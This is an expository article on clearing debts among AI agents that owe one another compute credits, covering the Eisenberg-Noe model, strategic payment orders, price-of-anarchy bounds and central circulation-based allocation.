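# Payment choices among AI agents that owe one another: how much decentralised clearing can lose, and whether central allocation repairs it

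## How debts between agents are cleared

Debt clearing is the settlement of debts that fall due together among parties who owe one another. It is routine while everyone can pay. If one party cannot pay in full, its creditors receive less than they expected and may be unable to pay their own debts, so what each party can pay depends on what the others pay. Economists study this problem mainly for banks and firms, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents that buy work, data or processor time from one another on credit.

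Suppose three agents, A, B and C, trade in compute credits, which are tokens that an agent can spend on processor time or transfer to another agent. A owes 60 credits to B and 60 to C. B owes 60 to A, and C owes nothing. A holds 30 credits, and B and C hold none. All the debts are due today. A cannot pay both its debts in full, because even if B pays everything it owes, A will have only 90 credits to cover debts of 120.

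Suppose A pays C first. C keeps the 30 credits, so B receives nothing and pays A nothing. Only 30 of the 180 credits of debt in the network are paid. Now suppose A pays B first. B pays the 30 credits back to A, and they repeat the exchange once, which clears A's debt to B. A then pays the 30 credits to C. A and B have used the same 30 credits for five payments, clearing 150 of the 180 credits of debt. C ends up with 30 credits in both cases, and A's order of payment changes only how much debt is cleared.

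### The Eisenberg-Noe model

The standard model of such situations comes from *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001). The European Central Bank has used the model in a framework for stress-testing banks, according to *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (Besting, Hoefer and Huth, 2026).

The model starts from an obligation network, in which arrows between agents show how much one owes another. Each agent also has external assets, which are what it holds before anyone inside the network pays it. An agent is insolvent if its total assets, including the payments it receives, are smaller than its total debts. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) sets out the three rules that determine the payments. An agent pays no more than it has, keeps nothing for itself while it has unpaid debts, and, if it cannot pay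 in full, pays every creditor the same fraction of the debt, which is called pro-rata payment.

Write pᵢ for the total that agent i pays, eᵢ for its external assets, Lᵢ for its total debts, and πⱼᵢ for the share of agent j's debts that j owes to i. The three rules together give one equation for each agent:

pᵢ = min( eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ , Lᵢ )

Each agent pays the smaller of what it has and what it owes. What it has depends on what other agents pay it, so the payments depend on one another. A clearing state is a set of payments that satisfies this rule for every agent at once. It is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule to these payments returns the same payments. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing state always exists and that it is unique under mild conditions. For example, it is unique if every agent starts with some assets of its own, according to *A Dynamic Default Contagion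 Model* (Feinstein and Sojmark, 2019).

As Caccioli and colleagues point out, the model assumes that all debts fall due on the same date and that no creditor ranks above another. It also assumes that insolvency itself causes no losses, though later versions allow an insolvent firm to lose part of its assets in the process. Applying the model to AI agents also requires that a credit from one agent be as good as a credit from any other. Compute credits can meet this condition, but a promise to carry out a particular task usually cannot.

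### Finding the clearing state

Eisenberg and Noe also gave a method for computing the payments, the fictitious default algorithm. It starts with every agent paying in full and finds any that would still fall short. It then recomputes the payments with those agents insolvent, and repeats until no new agent falls short. For A, B and C, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Supposed insolvent | A's assets (owes 120) | B's assets (owes 60) | C's assets (owes 0) | Newly insolvent |
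|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 30 + 60 = 90 | 60 | 60 | A |
| 2 | A | 30 + 60 = 90 | 45 | 45 | B |
| 3 | A and B | 60 | 30 | 30 | nobody |

In round 1, B looks safe because it expects 60 from A and owes 60. In round 2, A has only 90 to split equally between two equal debts, so B receives 45 and fails as well. In round 3, both agents pay out whatever they have. A's assets, a, and B's assets, b, then satisfy a = 30 + b and b = a/2, so a = 60 and b = 30. Each agent pays half of what it owes, and together they pay 90 of the 180 credits owed.

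Payments can only fall from one round to the next, so an agent that fails never recovers, and the method needs at most n rounds for n agents. Because the calculation starts from full payment and works down, it finds the largest clearing state when there is more than one.

Agents can reach this outcome without anyone running the calculation. *Banks as Tanks* (Sonin and Sonin, 2017) models each firm as a tank of money with pipes leading to its creditors, each pipe as wide as that creditor's share of the debt. A tank with money in it drains at a fixed rate, and an empty one passes on whatever flows in. If the rate in the example is one credit a minute, A sends half a credit a minute to B and half to C, and B sends its half back. A's stock therefore falls by half a credit a minute and runs out after 60 minutes, by which time A has paid 60 credits and B 30, as in the last row of the table. Decentralisation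 itself therefore causes no loss compared with the pro-rata clearing state, provided every agent follows the rule.

Some networks have several clearing states. If three agents without any assets each owe 10 to the next around a ring, any payment from 0 to 10 is consistent, as long as all three pay the same amount. Paying 10 amounts to set-off, which cancels debts around a closed loop simultaneously without cash changing hands. Most of the literature on payment choices assumes the largest clearing state, and therefore that such loops get cancelled. Besting and colleagues doubt this for a crisis without a central coordinator. They note that payments made one after another lead to the smallest clearing state, in which the agents in such a ring pay nothing. AI agents that settle by sending credits back and forth would also end up there unless their platform offers set-off. The other numerical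 examples in this section have only one clearing state for each set of payment rules, so their results don't depend on which clearing state is assumed.

### From a rule to a game

In the original model, A has nothing to decide. Once A's assets are known, the sizes of its debts determine every payment, and A may not withhold its credits. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou (2021) write in *Financial network games* that under proportional payment "there is no strategic decision making involved".

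Bertschinger, Hoefer and Schmand (2019), in *Strategic Payments in Financial Networks*, turn clearing into a game by dropping the pro-rata rule and keeping the other two. Each firm chooses a payment plan that states, for every amount it might have, how it would divide that amount among its creditors. The only constraints are that the plan may not overpay any debt and must use everything the firm has until all its debts are paid. The three authors renamed the journal version *Flow Allocation Games* (2025) because the game concerns flows in general rather than only finance, which makes it easier to carry over to credits among software agents.

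Bertschinger and colleagues study two kinds of plan. In contract-level priority, an agent pays each debt in full before starting the next, as A did above. Unit-level priority lets the agent decide separately where each unit of money goes. A could, for example, send its first 20 credits to B, the next 10 to C and the rest to B. Kanellopoulos and colleagues allow a mixture, in which a firm sorts its creditors into ranked groups and pays pro rata within each group.

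Each agent in this game is usually assumed to want the largest possible total assets. An insolvent agent has to pass everything on, so A ends up with no credits whichever order it picks, but its total assets measure how much of its debt it has paid: 30 if it pays C first, 60 under pro-rata payment, and 90 if it pays B first. Kanellopoulos and colleagues prefer this measure to equity, the value left over after debts, because equity is zero for every insolvent firm and so doesn't distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. The assumption is reasonable for firms but less secure for AI agents, since an agent that suffers nothing from its unpaid debts has no reason to prefer 90 to 30.

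Bertschinger and colleagues prove that a solvent agent's payment plan makes no difference to anyone, since the agent pays all its debts in any case. An insolvent agent can improve its own position only if some of what it pays comes back to it, which requires a loop of debts. A gains by paying B because B owes A. If B owed its 60 credits to C instead, A would have 30 credits whatever it did.

Freedom to choose whom to pay first need not be harmful. In the example, A pays B first out of self-interest, and the network clears 150 credits of debt, compared with 90 under pro-rata payment. Kanellopoulos and colleagues give a three-firm network in which the gap can be arbitrarily large. The firms' total assets are 3 under pro-rata payment and 2M + 2 if one firm pays the right creditor first, where M is the size of a debt and can be any large number. If M is 100, the total rises from 3 to 202. *Strategic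 Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks* (2026) drops a separate rule, that agents must pay out all they have, and lets banks delay payments they could make.

### Measuring the loss

Most of this work judges an outcome by total revenue, the sum of all agents' assets after clearing. When A pays B first, total revenue is 90 + 60 + 30 = 180. This equals the external assets (30) plus all payments made (150), so it counts a credit again each time the credit changes hands. Total revenue therefore measures debt cleared, and it can rise without the agents together owning more.

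A was the only agent with a choice to make, and its interest happened to match everyone else's. A single agent's interest can also conflict with the network's, as Bertschinger and colleagues show. Two agents with choices can fail to reach an outcome even when both prefer it. For example, suppose X and Y hold 5 credits each. Each owes 10 to the other and 20 to a third agent, Z, which has no credits or debts.

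| Payment order | X's assets | Y's assets | Z's assets | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both pay Z first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| X pays Y first, Y pays Z first | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| X and Y both pay pro rata | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 25 |
| X and Y pay each other first | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Both agents paying Z first is an equilibrium, because if X alone switches to paying Y first, Y forwards the money to Z and X still has 5. Paying each other first is also an equilibrium, since neither agent can have more than 5 + 10 = 15. Pro-rata payment is not an equilibrium, because if Y pays pro rata and X switches to paying Y first, X's assets rise from 7.5 to 10.

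A strong equilibrium is a set of choices from which no group of agents can deviate together so that every member gains. It is a strong equilibrium for X and Y to pay each other first, but not for them to pay Z first, because they could then switch together and go from 5 each to 15 each.

The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, which here is 40/20 = 2. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the measure for systems in which agents share a resource without cooperating. The price of stability divides the same optimum by the welfare of the best equilibrium, which gives 40/40 = 1. The best equilibrium is therefore optimal, but the agents may settle in one that clears far less debt.

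The ratio of 2 depends on how many credits X and Y start with. If each holds half a credit instead of 5, the best outcome is worth 22 and the worst equilibrium is worth 2, a ratio of 11. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that for Nash equilibria in general the ratio has no upper limit.

The bad outcome is an equilibrium, but that doesn't settle whether agents that learn by trial and error would stay in it. X neither gains nor loses by being the first to switch to paying Y. Once X has switched, Y does better by paying X first in return, which raises Y from 10 to 15. A single experiment could therefore be enough to move the pair to the good outcome.

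### Size of the loss and value of central assignment

When X and Y choose separately whom to pay, half the achievable total revenue is lost. Central assignment, in which one body decides which debts each insolvent agent's assets pay, could repair this loss by telling the two agents to pay each other first, and neither would want to disobey. This is harder in larger networks, because the body has to know all the debts and have the authority to direct payments. Besting and colleagues think it unlikely that any agency could dictate payments across the multinational financial system in a crisis. A company that runs all the agents on its own platform would be better placed to direct their payments, but if the agents belonged to many owners, it would face the same difficulties as a regulator.

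Theorems establish what can happen in some network, but not how often such networks occur. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) explains that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the participants reach an equilibrium. Simulations can test whether learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a fixed payoff rule, reach one. Experiments with agents built on large language models can test the more basic assumption that such agents pursue total assets at all when they cannot pay all they owe. Records from working payment systems can show how common loops of debt are and how much set-off recovers in practice. No study appears to have put learned agents into the clearing game itself, so any judgement about them has to rest on evidence from these related settings.

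## Theorems on how much separate payment choices can lose

X and Y lost half the achievable revenue by both paying Z first. Losses in other networks can be much larger, and they have no limit if each agent can change only its own plan. If groups of agents can switch together, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a factor of d, the length of the longest loop that credits have to travel in the best outcome. Both results concern total revenue and imply much less about what the agents own after clearing.

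### The rules of the game

The two constraints on an agent's payment plan have a simple mathematical form. Write fₑ(y) for what the agent pays on debt e when it has y credits in total, c(e) for the size of that debt and L for the sum of all its debts. Then

0 ≤ fₑ(y) ≤ c(e)  (capacity: no overpaying)

Σₑ fₑ(y) = min( y, L )  (no fraud: no holding back)

Plans must also be monotone, meaning that an agent with more credits never pays any creditor less. Bertschinger and colleagues give an example of a non-monotone plan that no set of payments can satisfy. An agent holds 1 credit and plans to pay its first creditor if it has 1 credit in total, but its second creditor if it has more. The first creditor owes the agent money and returns whatever it gets. If the agent pays the first creditor, the credit comes back and brings its total to 2, so it should have paid the second. If it pays the second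 creditor, nothing comes back and its total stays at 1, so it should have paid the first.

Contract-level and unit-level priorities are both monotone. Splitting a debt of 10 into ten debts of 1 turns a unit-level plan into a contract-level one, and several of the proofs use this conversion.

Once every agent has a plan, a simple procedure determines the payments. Each agent points at the creditor that will receive its next credit. The outside world counts as another participant, which supplies the external assets and receives whatever solvent agents have left over. Every participant now points at someone, so following the pointers must lead into a loop. Credits go round this loop until they pay off one of its debts. The agent that owed that debt then points at its next creditor, and the search for a loop starts again. The procedure ends when no loop remains.

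Only the plans of insolvent agents affect the result, and the no-fraud constraint does not leave these agents worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that an agent holding credits back can always pay them out instead without making itself or any other agent worse off. Paying out more can only increase what other agents have, and some of the credits may return to the agent that paid them.

Agents can influence what they receive only through loops, so every combination of plans in a loop-free network is a strong equilibrium. Some of these equilibria still produce much less total revenue than others. For example, suppose an agent with 1 credit owes 1 to a creditor that has no debts, and 1 to the first of eight agents in a chain, each of which owes 1 to the next. Total revenue is 2 if the agent pays the lone creditor and 9 if it pays the chain, but the agent has 1 credit either way. In *On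 Priority-Proportional Payments in Financial Networks*, Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou prove that pro-rata payment in a loop-free network of n agents loses at most a factor of n/2. Their argument also applies to any other order of payment.

### An equilibrium that clears nothing

The simplest network with unlimited loss has two agents that choose which creditor to pay first. Each owes 1 credit to the other and 1 to an outside creditor of its own, and nobody holds any credits. If both agents rank their outside creditors first, no payment takes place and total revenue is 0. If only one switches, the other still ranks its outside creditor first, so no loop forms and revenue stays at 0. Ranking outside creditors first is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If both switch, their debts to each other form a loop, set-off cancels it, and total revenue is 2. The price of anarchy is 2 divided by 0, so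 it is unbounded.

One objection is that the 2 credits of revenue don't originate from any agent's external assets. Kanellopoulos and colleagues therefore allow only what they call proper payments, in which all the money in circulation must come from such assets. Under this rule, both outcomes of the two-agent game have revenue 0, so there is no loss.

They also show that the loss can be unlimited under proper payments. In their network, one agent holds 1 credit and owes 1 to each of two creditors. The first creditor has no debts. The second owes a large amount M to a fourth agent, which owes M back. If the first agent pays the first creditor, total revenue is 2. If it pays the second, the credit can pass back and forth between the second creditor and the fourth agent until both debts of M are paid, and total revenue is 2M + 2. The first agent has 1 credit in either case. But this example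 has the opposite weakness, because it works only without set-off. With set-off, the two debts of M would cancel whichever creditor the first agent paid, and total revenue would be 2M + 2 in both cases.

Both problems disappear if X and Y hold a little money. Suppose each holds 1 credit and owes 1,000 to the other and 2,000 to Z. If both pay Z first, total revenue is 4. If they pay each other first, it is 2,004, or 501 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the debts grow. It is the same with and without set-off because each combination of plans has only one clearing state.

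In the games with two choosers, agents that can exchange messages could agree to switch. The remaining question is whether any loss persists after such agreements.

### A ring in which no group can gain

In one example, ten agents form a ring in which each owes 1 credit to the next, and agent 10 owes 1 to agent 1. Agent 1 also owes 1 to agent 10. Nobody has external assets, and set-off cancels any loop that the agents' plans create. Agent 1 is the only one that can choose whom to pay, because every other agent has a single creditor.

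If agent 1 pays agent 10 first, agent 10 then pays agent 1, and total revenue is 2. If agent 1 pays agent 2 first, the payment travels round the whole ring and total revenue is 10. Agent 1 receives 1 credit either way, because its only debtor, agent 10, owes it just 1 credit. In a ring of n agents, the two revenues are 2 and n. Bertschinger and colleagues use a three-agent ring of this kind.

Paying agent 10 first is a strong equilibrium. The outcome changes only if agent 1 changes its plan, so any group that wants a different outcome must include agent 1. Every member of the group has to gain, and agent 1 cannot, because it already receives everything agent 10 owes it. Agents 2 to 9 would each receive 1 credit more if agent 1 switched, but they could not reward it for switching, because each would owe that credit to its neighbour.

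The result depends on requiring every member of the group to gain. If it were enough for some to gain and none to lose, agents 1 and 2 could switch together and the bad outcome would not be stable. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that in some networks no outcome satisfies this stricter idea of stability.

Set-off is not essential to the ring. If agent 1 holds 0.01 credits, it can clear either loop by sending that amount around it 100 times. Total revenue is then 2.10 if agent 1 pays agent 10 first and 10.02 if it pays agent 2 first. Agent 1 has 1.01 credits in both cases.

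Partial set-off can even cause the loss. A platform that automatically cancels debts between pairs of agents would cancel the two debts between agents 1 and 10. The other nine debts would remain unpaid, because they form no loop and the agents have no credits to pay them. Cancelling the long loop instead would leave only one debt unpaid.

Kanellopoulos and colleagues suggest studying agents that always rank debts whose payment can flow back to them above other debts. This rule would make X and Y pay each other first. It would not help in the ring, because both of agent 1's debts lie on loops. Agent 1 would need a different reason to prefer the longer loop, such as an instruction from the platform, which it could follow at no cost to itself.

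### Short loops limit the loss

Bertschinger and colleagues prove a limit on how bad strong equilibria can be when agents use unit-level priorities. The payments with the highest total revenue can be split into loops that each carry one credit, counting the outside world as one stop. If d is the length of the longest loop in the split that makes this loop as short as possible, then the price of anarchy for strong equilibria is at most d.

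The proof compares the number of loops with the revenue. Suppose the best payments split into k loops. Each loop contributes at most d to total revenue, so the best revenue is at most dk.

If one of these loops carried no payment in any strong equilibrium, its members could agree to rank the debts in that loop first. All existing payments would continue, and each member would receive one more credit. A strong equilibrium rules out such an agreement, so each of the k loops carries at least one payment. The loops share no unit of debt, so these are k separate payments, and the equilibrium revenue is at least k. The best revenue is therefore at most dk/k = d times as high.

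In the ring of ten, d is 10 and the actual loss is a factor of 5. A more elaborate network comes closer to the bound. For every d, Bertschinger and colleagues construct one in which the loss is a factor of d − 1. With d = 5, it has 17 agents, five of which form a ring where each owes 1 to the next. Each of agents 2 to 5 also owes 1 to the first of its own three side agents, whose debts lead back to the previous agent in the ring. For example, agent 2's side path leads to agent 1, and agent 1's debt to agent 2 completes another loop of five.

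If agents 2 to 5 all put the ring first, one credit goes round it and total revenue is 5. If they all put their side paths first, four loops of five agents carry a credit each and total revenue is 20.

The outcome with revenue 5 is nevertheless a strong equilibrium. Agent 5's only debtor, agent 4, already pays it in full, so agent 5 cannot gain and will not join any group that switches. As long as agent 5 keeps paying into the ring, its side path brings nothing back to agent 4, so agent 4 cannot gain either. The same reasoning then applies to agent 3 and agent 2. The network would reach its best outcome only if all four of these agents switched.

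These bounds make it useful to know how long the loops are in a network of AI agents. Joint switching keeps the loss small if agents mostly trade in pairs and credits quickly return to their senders, but the guarantee is weak if work passes through long chains of subcontractors before any credit comes back. In both cases, agents must find and agree on every switch that would benefit all its participants. When agents cannot act together, the loss can be unlimited even with loops of length 2, as in the two-agent game.

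### The difficulty of finding the best order

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays its best reply, the plan that gives it the most assets given everyone else's plans. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that finding a best reply can be very hard. Deciding whether an agent has a plan that brings it at least k credits is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

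The proof turns a logic puzzle into a debt network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and clauses that certain values satisfy, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. For each variable, the agent with the choice can send a credit along a "true" path or a "false" path. Both paths lead back through the same debt of 1 credit, so only one of them can return a payment to the agent this way. Each clause returns one further credit if the agent has chosen a value that satisfies it. Finding the most profitable order of payment therefore solves the puzzle. Every debt is 1 credit and no agent has external assets, so the difficulty comes entirely from the pattern of debts.

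The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, but small cases are manageable. An agent with ten creditors can rank them in 3,628,800 ways, and a computer can try them all if the agent knows the rest of the network. AI agents may often lack that knowledge. To compare two orders of payment, an agent has to know what the others owe and how they will pay, including agents it has never dealt with.

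Agents that cannot find their best replies may never settle in an equilibrium. They could then do worse than the worst equilibrium, or do better by exploring. But outcomes can be bad even when the calculations are easy. In the ring, Agent 1 has only two plans to compare, and comparing them gives it no reason to choose the one that is better for the network.

### Ranking whole debts

The limit of d assumes unit-level priorities, but a simple agent might pay its invoices one at a time. Bertschinger and colleagues show that restricting agents to contract-level priorities creates further problems, including networks with no equilibrium.

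In their example, two agents, P and Q, hold 2 credits each. Each can first pay either a common creditor, H, or its own side creditor, which will return 1 credit. H can return up to 2 credits to each agent through intermediaries, but it serves P's intermediary before Q's. The table gives the total assets of P and Q.

| | Q pays H first | Q pays its side creditor first |
|---|---|---|
| P pays H first | P 4, Q 4 | P 4, Q 3 |
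| P pays its side creditor first | P 5, Q 2 | P 3, Q 3 |

If both pay H, P does better by switching to its side creditor, because Q's payment alone is enough for H to send 2 credits back to P. Q then gets nothing back from H and switches to its own side creditor. Now nobody pays H, so P returns to it. P's payment then covers what H sends to P, so Q can gain by paying H as well, and both are paying H again. If H served Q first, the same cycle would occur with the roles reversed.

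P and Q would therefore keep changing their plans as long as each replied to the other's last choice. This result concerns fixed plans. If agents can choose their rankings at random, an equilibrium always exists, as in any game with finitely many plans, but these theorems do not cover the revenue in such an equilibrium.

P and Q's network does have an equilibrium under the mixed rule of Kanellopoulos and colleagues, which uses pro-rata payment within ranked groups, but their paper gives another network that has none. Changing what one agent receives by about a quarter of a credit is enough to create an equilibrium in that second network. Whether agents can settle may therefore depend on details that seem unimportant.

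Under both contract-level priorities and this mixed rule, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) to decide whether a given network has an equilibrium, and also to find an equilibrium in a network that is guaranteed to have one. Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set of plans is an equilibrium is NP-hard under the mixed rule.

Even when equilibria exist, the best one can be poor. Bertschinger and colleagues show this with a version of the ring in which agent 1 owes 101 credits each to agents 2 and 10, agent 10 owes 101 to agent 1, and every other debt is 100.

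| Agent 1's plan | Agent 1's assets | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pay agent 10 first | 101 | 202 |
| Pay agent 2 first | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pay 100 to agent 2, then 1 to agent 10 | 101 | 1,002 |

Contract-level priorities allow only the first two plans. Agent 1 prefers the first because it brings one more credit, so the only equilibrium has about a fifth of the achievable revenue. In a ring of n agents, the loss approaches a factor of n/2 as the debts grow. Because the equilibrium is unique, this factor is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability, and neither negotiation nor a better starting point would help.

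The third plan, which requires unit-level priority, gives agent 1 its extra credit and sends almost all the money round the long loop. The conflict between agent 1 and the network therefore comes from the rule that agent 1 must finish paying one debt before starting another. A platform for AI agents could avoid this loss by accepting part-payments, which is easy with compute credits but may be impossible with tasks that an agent must deliver whole.

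If agents can change only their own plans, even the best contract-level equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the optimum. Bertschinger and colleagues connect P and Q's network to another group of agents with a large loop of debts. P and Q can settle only if the other group sends them a credit, which it does only when it leaves its own loop unused. The network then has an equilibrium, but loses almost all the revenue it could have had.

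### What total revenue leaves out

All the losses so far are in revenue, which counts the same credit each time it is paid. Raising X's and Y's debts to each other therefore increases the price of anarchy, although it makes neither of them richer or poorer. Cancelling those debts before anyone pays would eliminate the loss.

What agents own after clearing behaves quite differently. Write aᵢ for agent i's total assets, pᵢ for its total payments and eᵢ for its external assets. Every payment inside the network adds to one agent's assets and to another agent's payments, so adding up over all agents gives

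Σᵢ ( aᵢ − pᵢ ) = Σᵢ eᵢ

An insolvent agent pays out everything it has, so its term on the left is zero. A solvent agent's term is the surplus it keeps. The total surplus therefore equals the total external assets, whatever order the agents choose. In the original example with X, Y and Z, Z ended up with 10 credits in every row of the table, the same 10 that X and Y started with.

Kanellopoulos and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is 1 if welfare is the sum of surpluses and agents care only about their own surplus. An insolvent agent has no surplus under any plan, so every combination of plans is an equilibrium, and all of them give the same total surplus. The order of payment can still affect which creditor ends up with the money.

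In the journal version, Bertschinger and colleagues replace total revenue with the total amount of debt paid, which leaves out external assets. Their general bounds stay the same. The ratio has no limit for Nash equilibria, and for strong equilibria it is between d − 1 and d in the worst case. For the best strong equilibrium under contract-level priorities, it is about n/2. The ratio in a particular example can change. When X and Y hold 5 credits each, they pay 30 credits of debt in the best outcome and 10 in the worst, so the ratio is 3 instead of 2.

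Bertschinger and colleagues also consider the number of solvent agents, which may matter more to a platform operator than either sum. These measures can differ widely, as in the ring of ten.

| Agent 1 pays first | Debt paid, out of 11 | Solvent agents | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Agent 1's choice determines whether eight other agents are solvent, without changing the total surplus. This ratio of 9 to 1 is the worst possible for ten agents, because Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy for the number of solvent agents is exactly n − 1, for both Nash and strong equilibria. The ratio cannot be higher because at least one agent is always solvent, and if all n could be solvent at once, their plans would make no difference. A ratio of n − 1 also occurs in networks with d = 3, so short loops do not protect agents from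 insolvency, although they protect total revenue.

The number of insolvent agents affects wealth once default itself destroys something. Kanellopoulos and colleagues model this by letting an insolvent agent use only a fraction α of its external assets and a fraction β of the payments it receives. If default destroys external assets alone, so that β = 1, total surplus is

Σ eᵢ − (1 − α) Σ eᵢ (insolvent agents only)

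where the first sum covers all agents. At best nobody fails and the network keeps everything. At worst everyone fails and it keeps a fraction α. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/α. If an insolvent agent loses a fifth of its external assets, for example, the best outcome leaves at most 1.25 times as much wealth as the worst.

There is no such limit if default also destroys part of each incoming payment. In one of their networks, with β set to one half, the only external assets are 3 credits, which their holder owes and pays to an insolvent agent, D. Another agent, S, owes D 1 credit. D receives 4 credits in total, loses half of them because it is insolvent, and has 2 left to pay out. If D pays S, then S pays its debt of 1 and keeps 1. If D instead pays F, which is also insolvent, F loses half of the payment and passes the remaining 1 credit to S. S owes that credit to D, so nobody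 has any surplus. D receives 4 credits in both cases, so it has no reason to avoid paying F, even though this leaves the network with no surplus.

Whether separate payment choices can make AI agents poorer therefore depends on what the platform does when an agent defaults. If it only records the unpaid balance, a bad order of payment leaves more debts open but destroys no credits. If it suspends insolvent agents, their reserved processor time expires and their half-finished work is wasted, so each avoidable default causes a real loss. A charge on an insolvent agent's own holdings corresponds to α, and a charge on every payment that passes through the agent corresponds to β. The second charge is more dangerous because credits that pass through several insolvent agents shrink at each one.

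## Theorems on what a central allocator can achieve

In the ring of ten, agent 1 receives 1 credit whichever creditor it pays first, so its choice can reduce the network's revenue to a fifth of what is achievable without reducing its own. A central body that knows all the debts could choose for it. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that if agents can pay by the unit, a central body can always compute payments with the highest possible total revenue, and that these payments form a strong equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

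### Computing the best payments

The computation is a search for a circulation, a flow in which every participant passes on exactly as much as it receives. The outside world again counts as a participant, called the auxiliary source. The source sends each agent that agent's external assets, and every agent can send any amount back to the source. The flow along each debt cannot exceed the amount owed.

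The centre then finds the circulation with the largest total flow. Write eᵢ for the external assets of agent i and fₑ for the payment on debt e. Then

total flow = 2 Σᵢ eᵢ + Σₑ fₑ = Σᵢ eᵢ + total revenue

The external assets count twice because they leave the source and later return to it. Their total is fixed, so the largest flow also gives the highest total revenue. In the largest flow, no agent keeps credits while it has unpaid debts. If an agent sent a credit straight back to the source while it still owed another agent, routing the credit through that creditor would add a payment and make the flow larger.

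Finally, the flow on each debt becomes a threshold. An agent pays every debt up to its threshold, in any order, before it pays more on any of them. X and Y, who hold 5 credits each, each have a threshold of 10 credits on the debt to the other and 5 on the debt to Z. These thresholds give the highest possible total revenue, 40 credits.

In the ring nobody has external assets, so the source plays no part. A computer can find the largest circulation by starting from any circulation and making changes that increase the flow. Suppose it starts with the short loop, in which agents 1 and 10 pay each other and the flow is 2. It can replace agent 1's direct payment to agent 10 with the nine payments that lead from agent 1 through agents 2 to 9 to agent 10. Every agent still passes on what it receives, and the flow rises by 9 − 1 = 8, to 10. No further change can increase it, because every loop uses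 agent 10's debt of 1 credit to agent 1. Agent 1's thresholds are therefore 1 for agent 2 and 0 for agent 10.

A mediator without authority could not bring about that withdrawal. *Seniorities and Minimal Clearing in Financial Network Games* (Hoefer and Wilhelmi, 2022) proves that agents can reach a strong equilibrium from any starting point through joint switches that benefit everyone who takes part. They need at most one switch per debt, but each switch only adds payments. If the ring starts with the short loop, no payment can be added, so the process ends at once with a revenue of 2.

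Known algorithms find the largest circulation in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of agents and debts, regardless of the size of the debts. The centre's problem is therefore easier than finding a single agent's best reply, which is NP-complete.

### Why no group gains by disobeying

Suppose a group of agents abandons the central plan and every member ends up with more credits. Each member's external assets are unchanged, so at least one of its debtors must be paying it more. If that debtor belongs to the group, it has more credits by assumption. If it is outside the group, it still follows its thresholds, and under a monotone plan it pays more only when it has more. Either way, the debtor has more credits, so one of its own debtors must be paying it more too.

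Tracing the extra credits back in this way eventually leads to an agent already visited, because there are finitely many agents. This gives a loop of debts on which every payment has increased, so each debt must have had room for another payment under the central plan. The centre could therefore have sent more credits round the loop, so its circulation was not the largest.

The argument rules out only switches from which every member gains. In the ring, the outcome still depends on agent 1 following instructions when it is indifferent.

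Some creditors lose under the central plan and cannot resist it. In the earlier example with a lone creditor and a chain of eight agents, the centre sends the debtor's only credit down the chain, which gives a total revenue of 9. The lone creditor gets nothing, and it has no debts, so it has no payment plan to change.

The centre could pursue a goal other than total revenue. Hoefer and Wilhelmi prove that if a welfare measure rises whenever some payments rise and none fall, the outcome that maximises it is also a strong equilibrium. One such measure is based on the product of all agents' total assets, which penalises leaving anyone with nothing. In the chain example, this product is largest when the debtor sends 8/9 of its credit down the chain and 1/9 to the lone creditor. Total revenue then falls only from 9 to about 8.2.

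### Knowledge, divisible payments and authority

A single debt missing from the centre's records can undo most of the benefit of central allocation. If the centre does not know that agent 5 owes agent 6, it cannot find the long loop in the ring, so it tells agent 1 to pay agent 10 first. Revenue is then 2 instead of 10, although the centre knows ten of the eleven debts. A debt that exists only in the centre's records does more damage. If agent 5 owed nothing but the centre's records showed a debt to agent 6, the centre would still tell agent 1 to pay agent 2 first, no loop would form, and revenue would be 0.

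The payments must also be divisible. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that under contract-level priorities it is NP-hard to compute the payments with the highest revenue. A small example shows why. A coordinator owes 3 credits to each of three suppliers. The first supplier owes 1 credit each to workers 1, 2 and 3, the second to workers 3, 4 and 5, and the third to workers 1, 5 and 6. Each worker owes 1 credit to the coordinator. Nobody holds any credits, and set-off clears debts that form a loop.

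With unit-level priorities, the coordinator sends 3 credits to the first supplier, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. All six workers pay the coordinator, and total revenue is 18. With contract-level priorities, the coordinator must finish paying one supplier before it starts on the next. The supplier it pays first brings back 3 credits. The next supplier shares a worker with that one, and the worker has already paid its debt, so only 2 more credits come back. The coordinator cannot finish paying this supplier, so the payments stop and total revenue is 15.

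Two suppliers with no workers in common would avoid the problem. In a large network, the centre would have to find suppliers that together cover every worker exactly once, which is an NP-complete problem. The theorem does not show how close a fast approximation could come to the best revenue.

Contract-level priorities also give agents a reason to disobey. In the version of the ring with debts of 100 and 101, the centre would have to compel agent 1 to keep to the long loop, because agent 1 gets 1 credit more from the short one.

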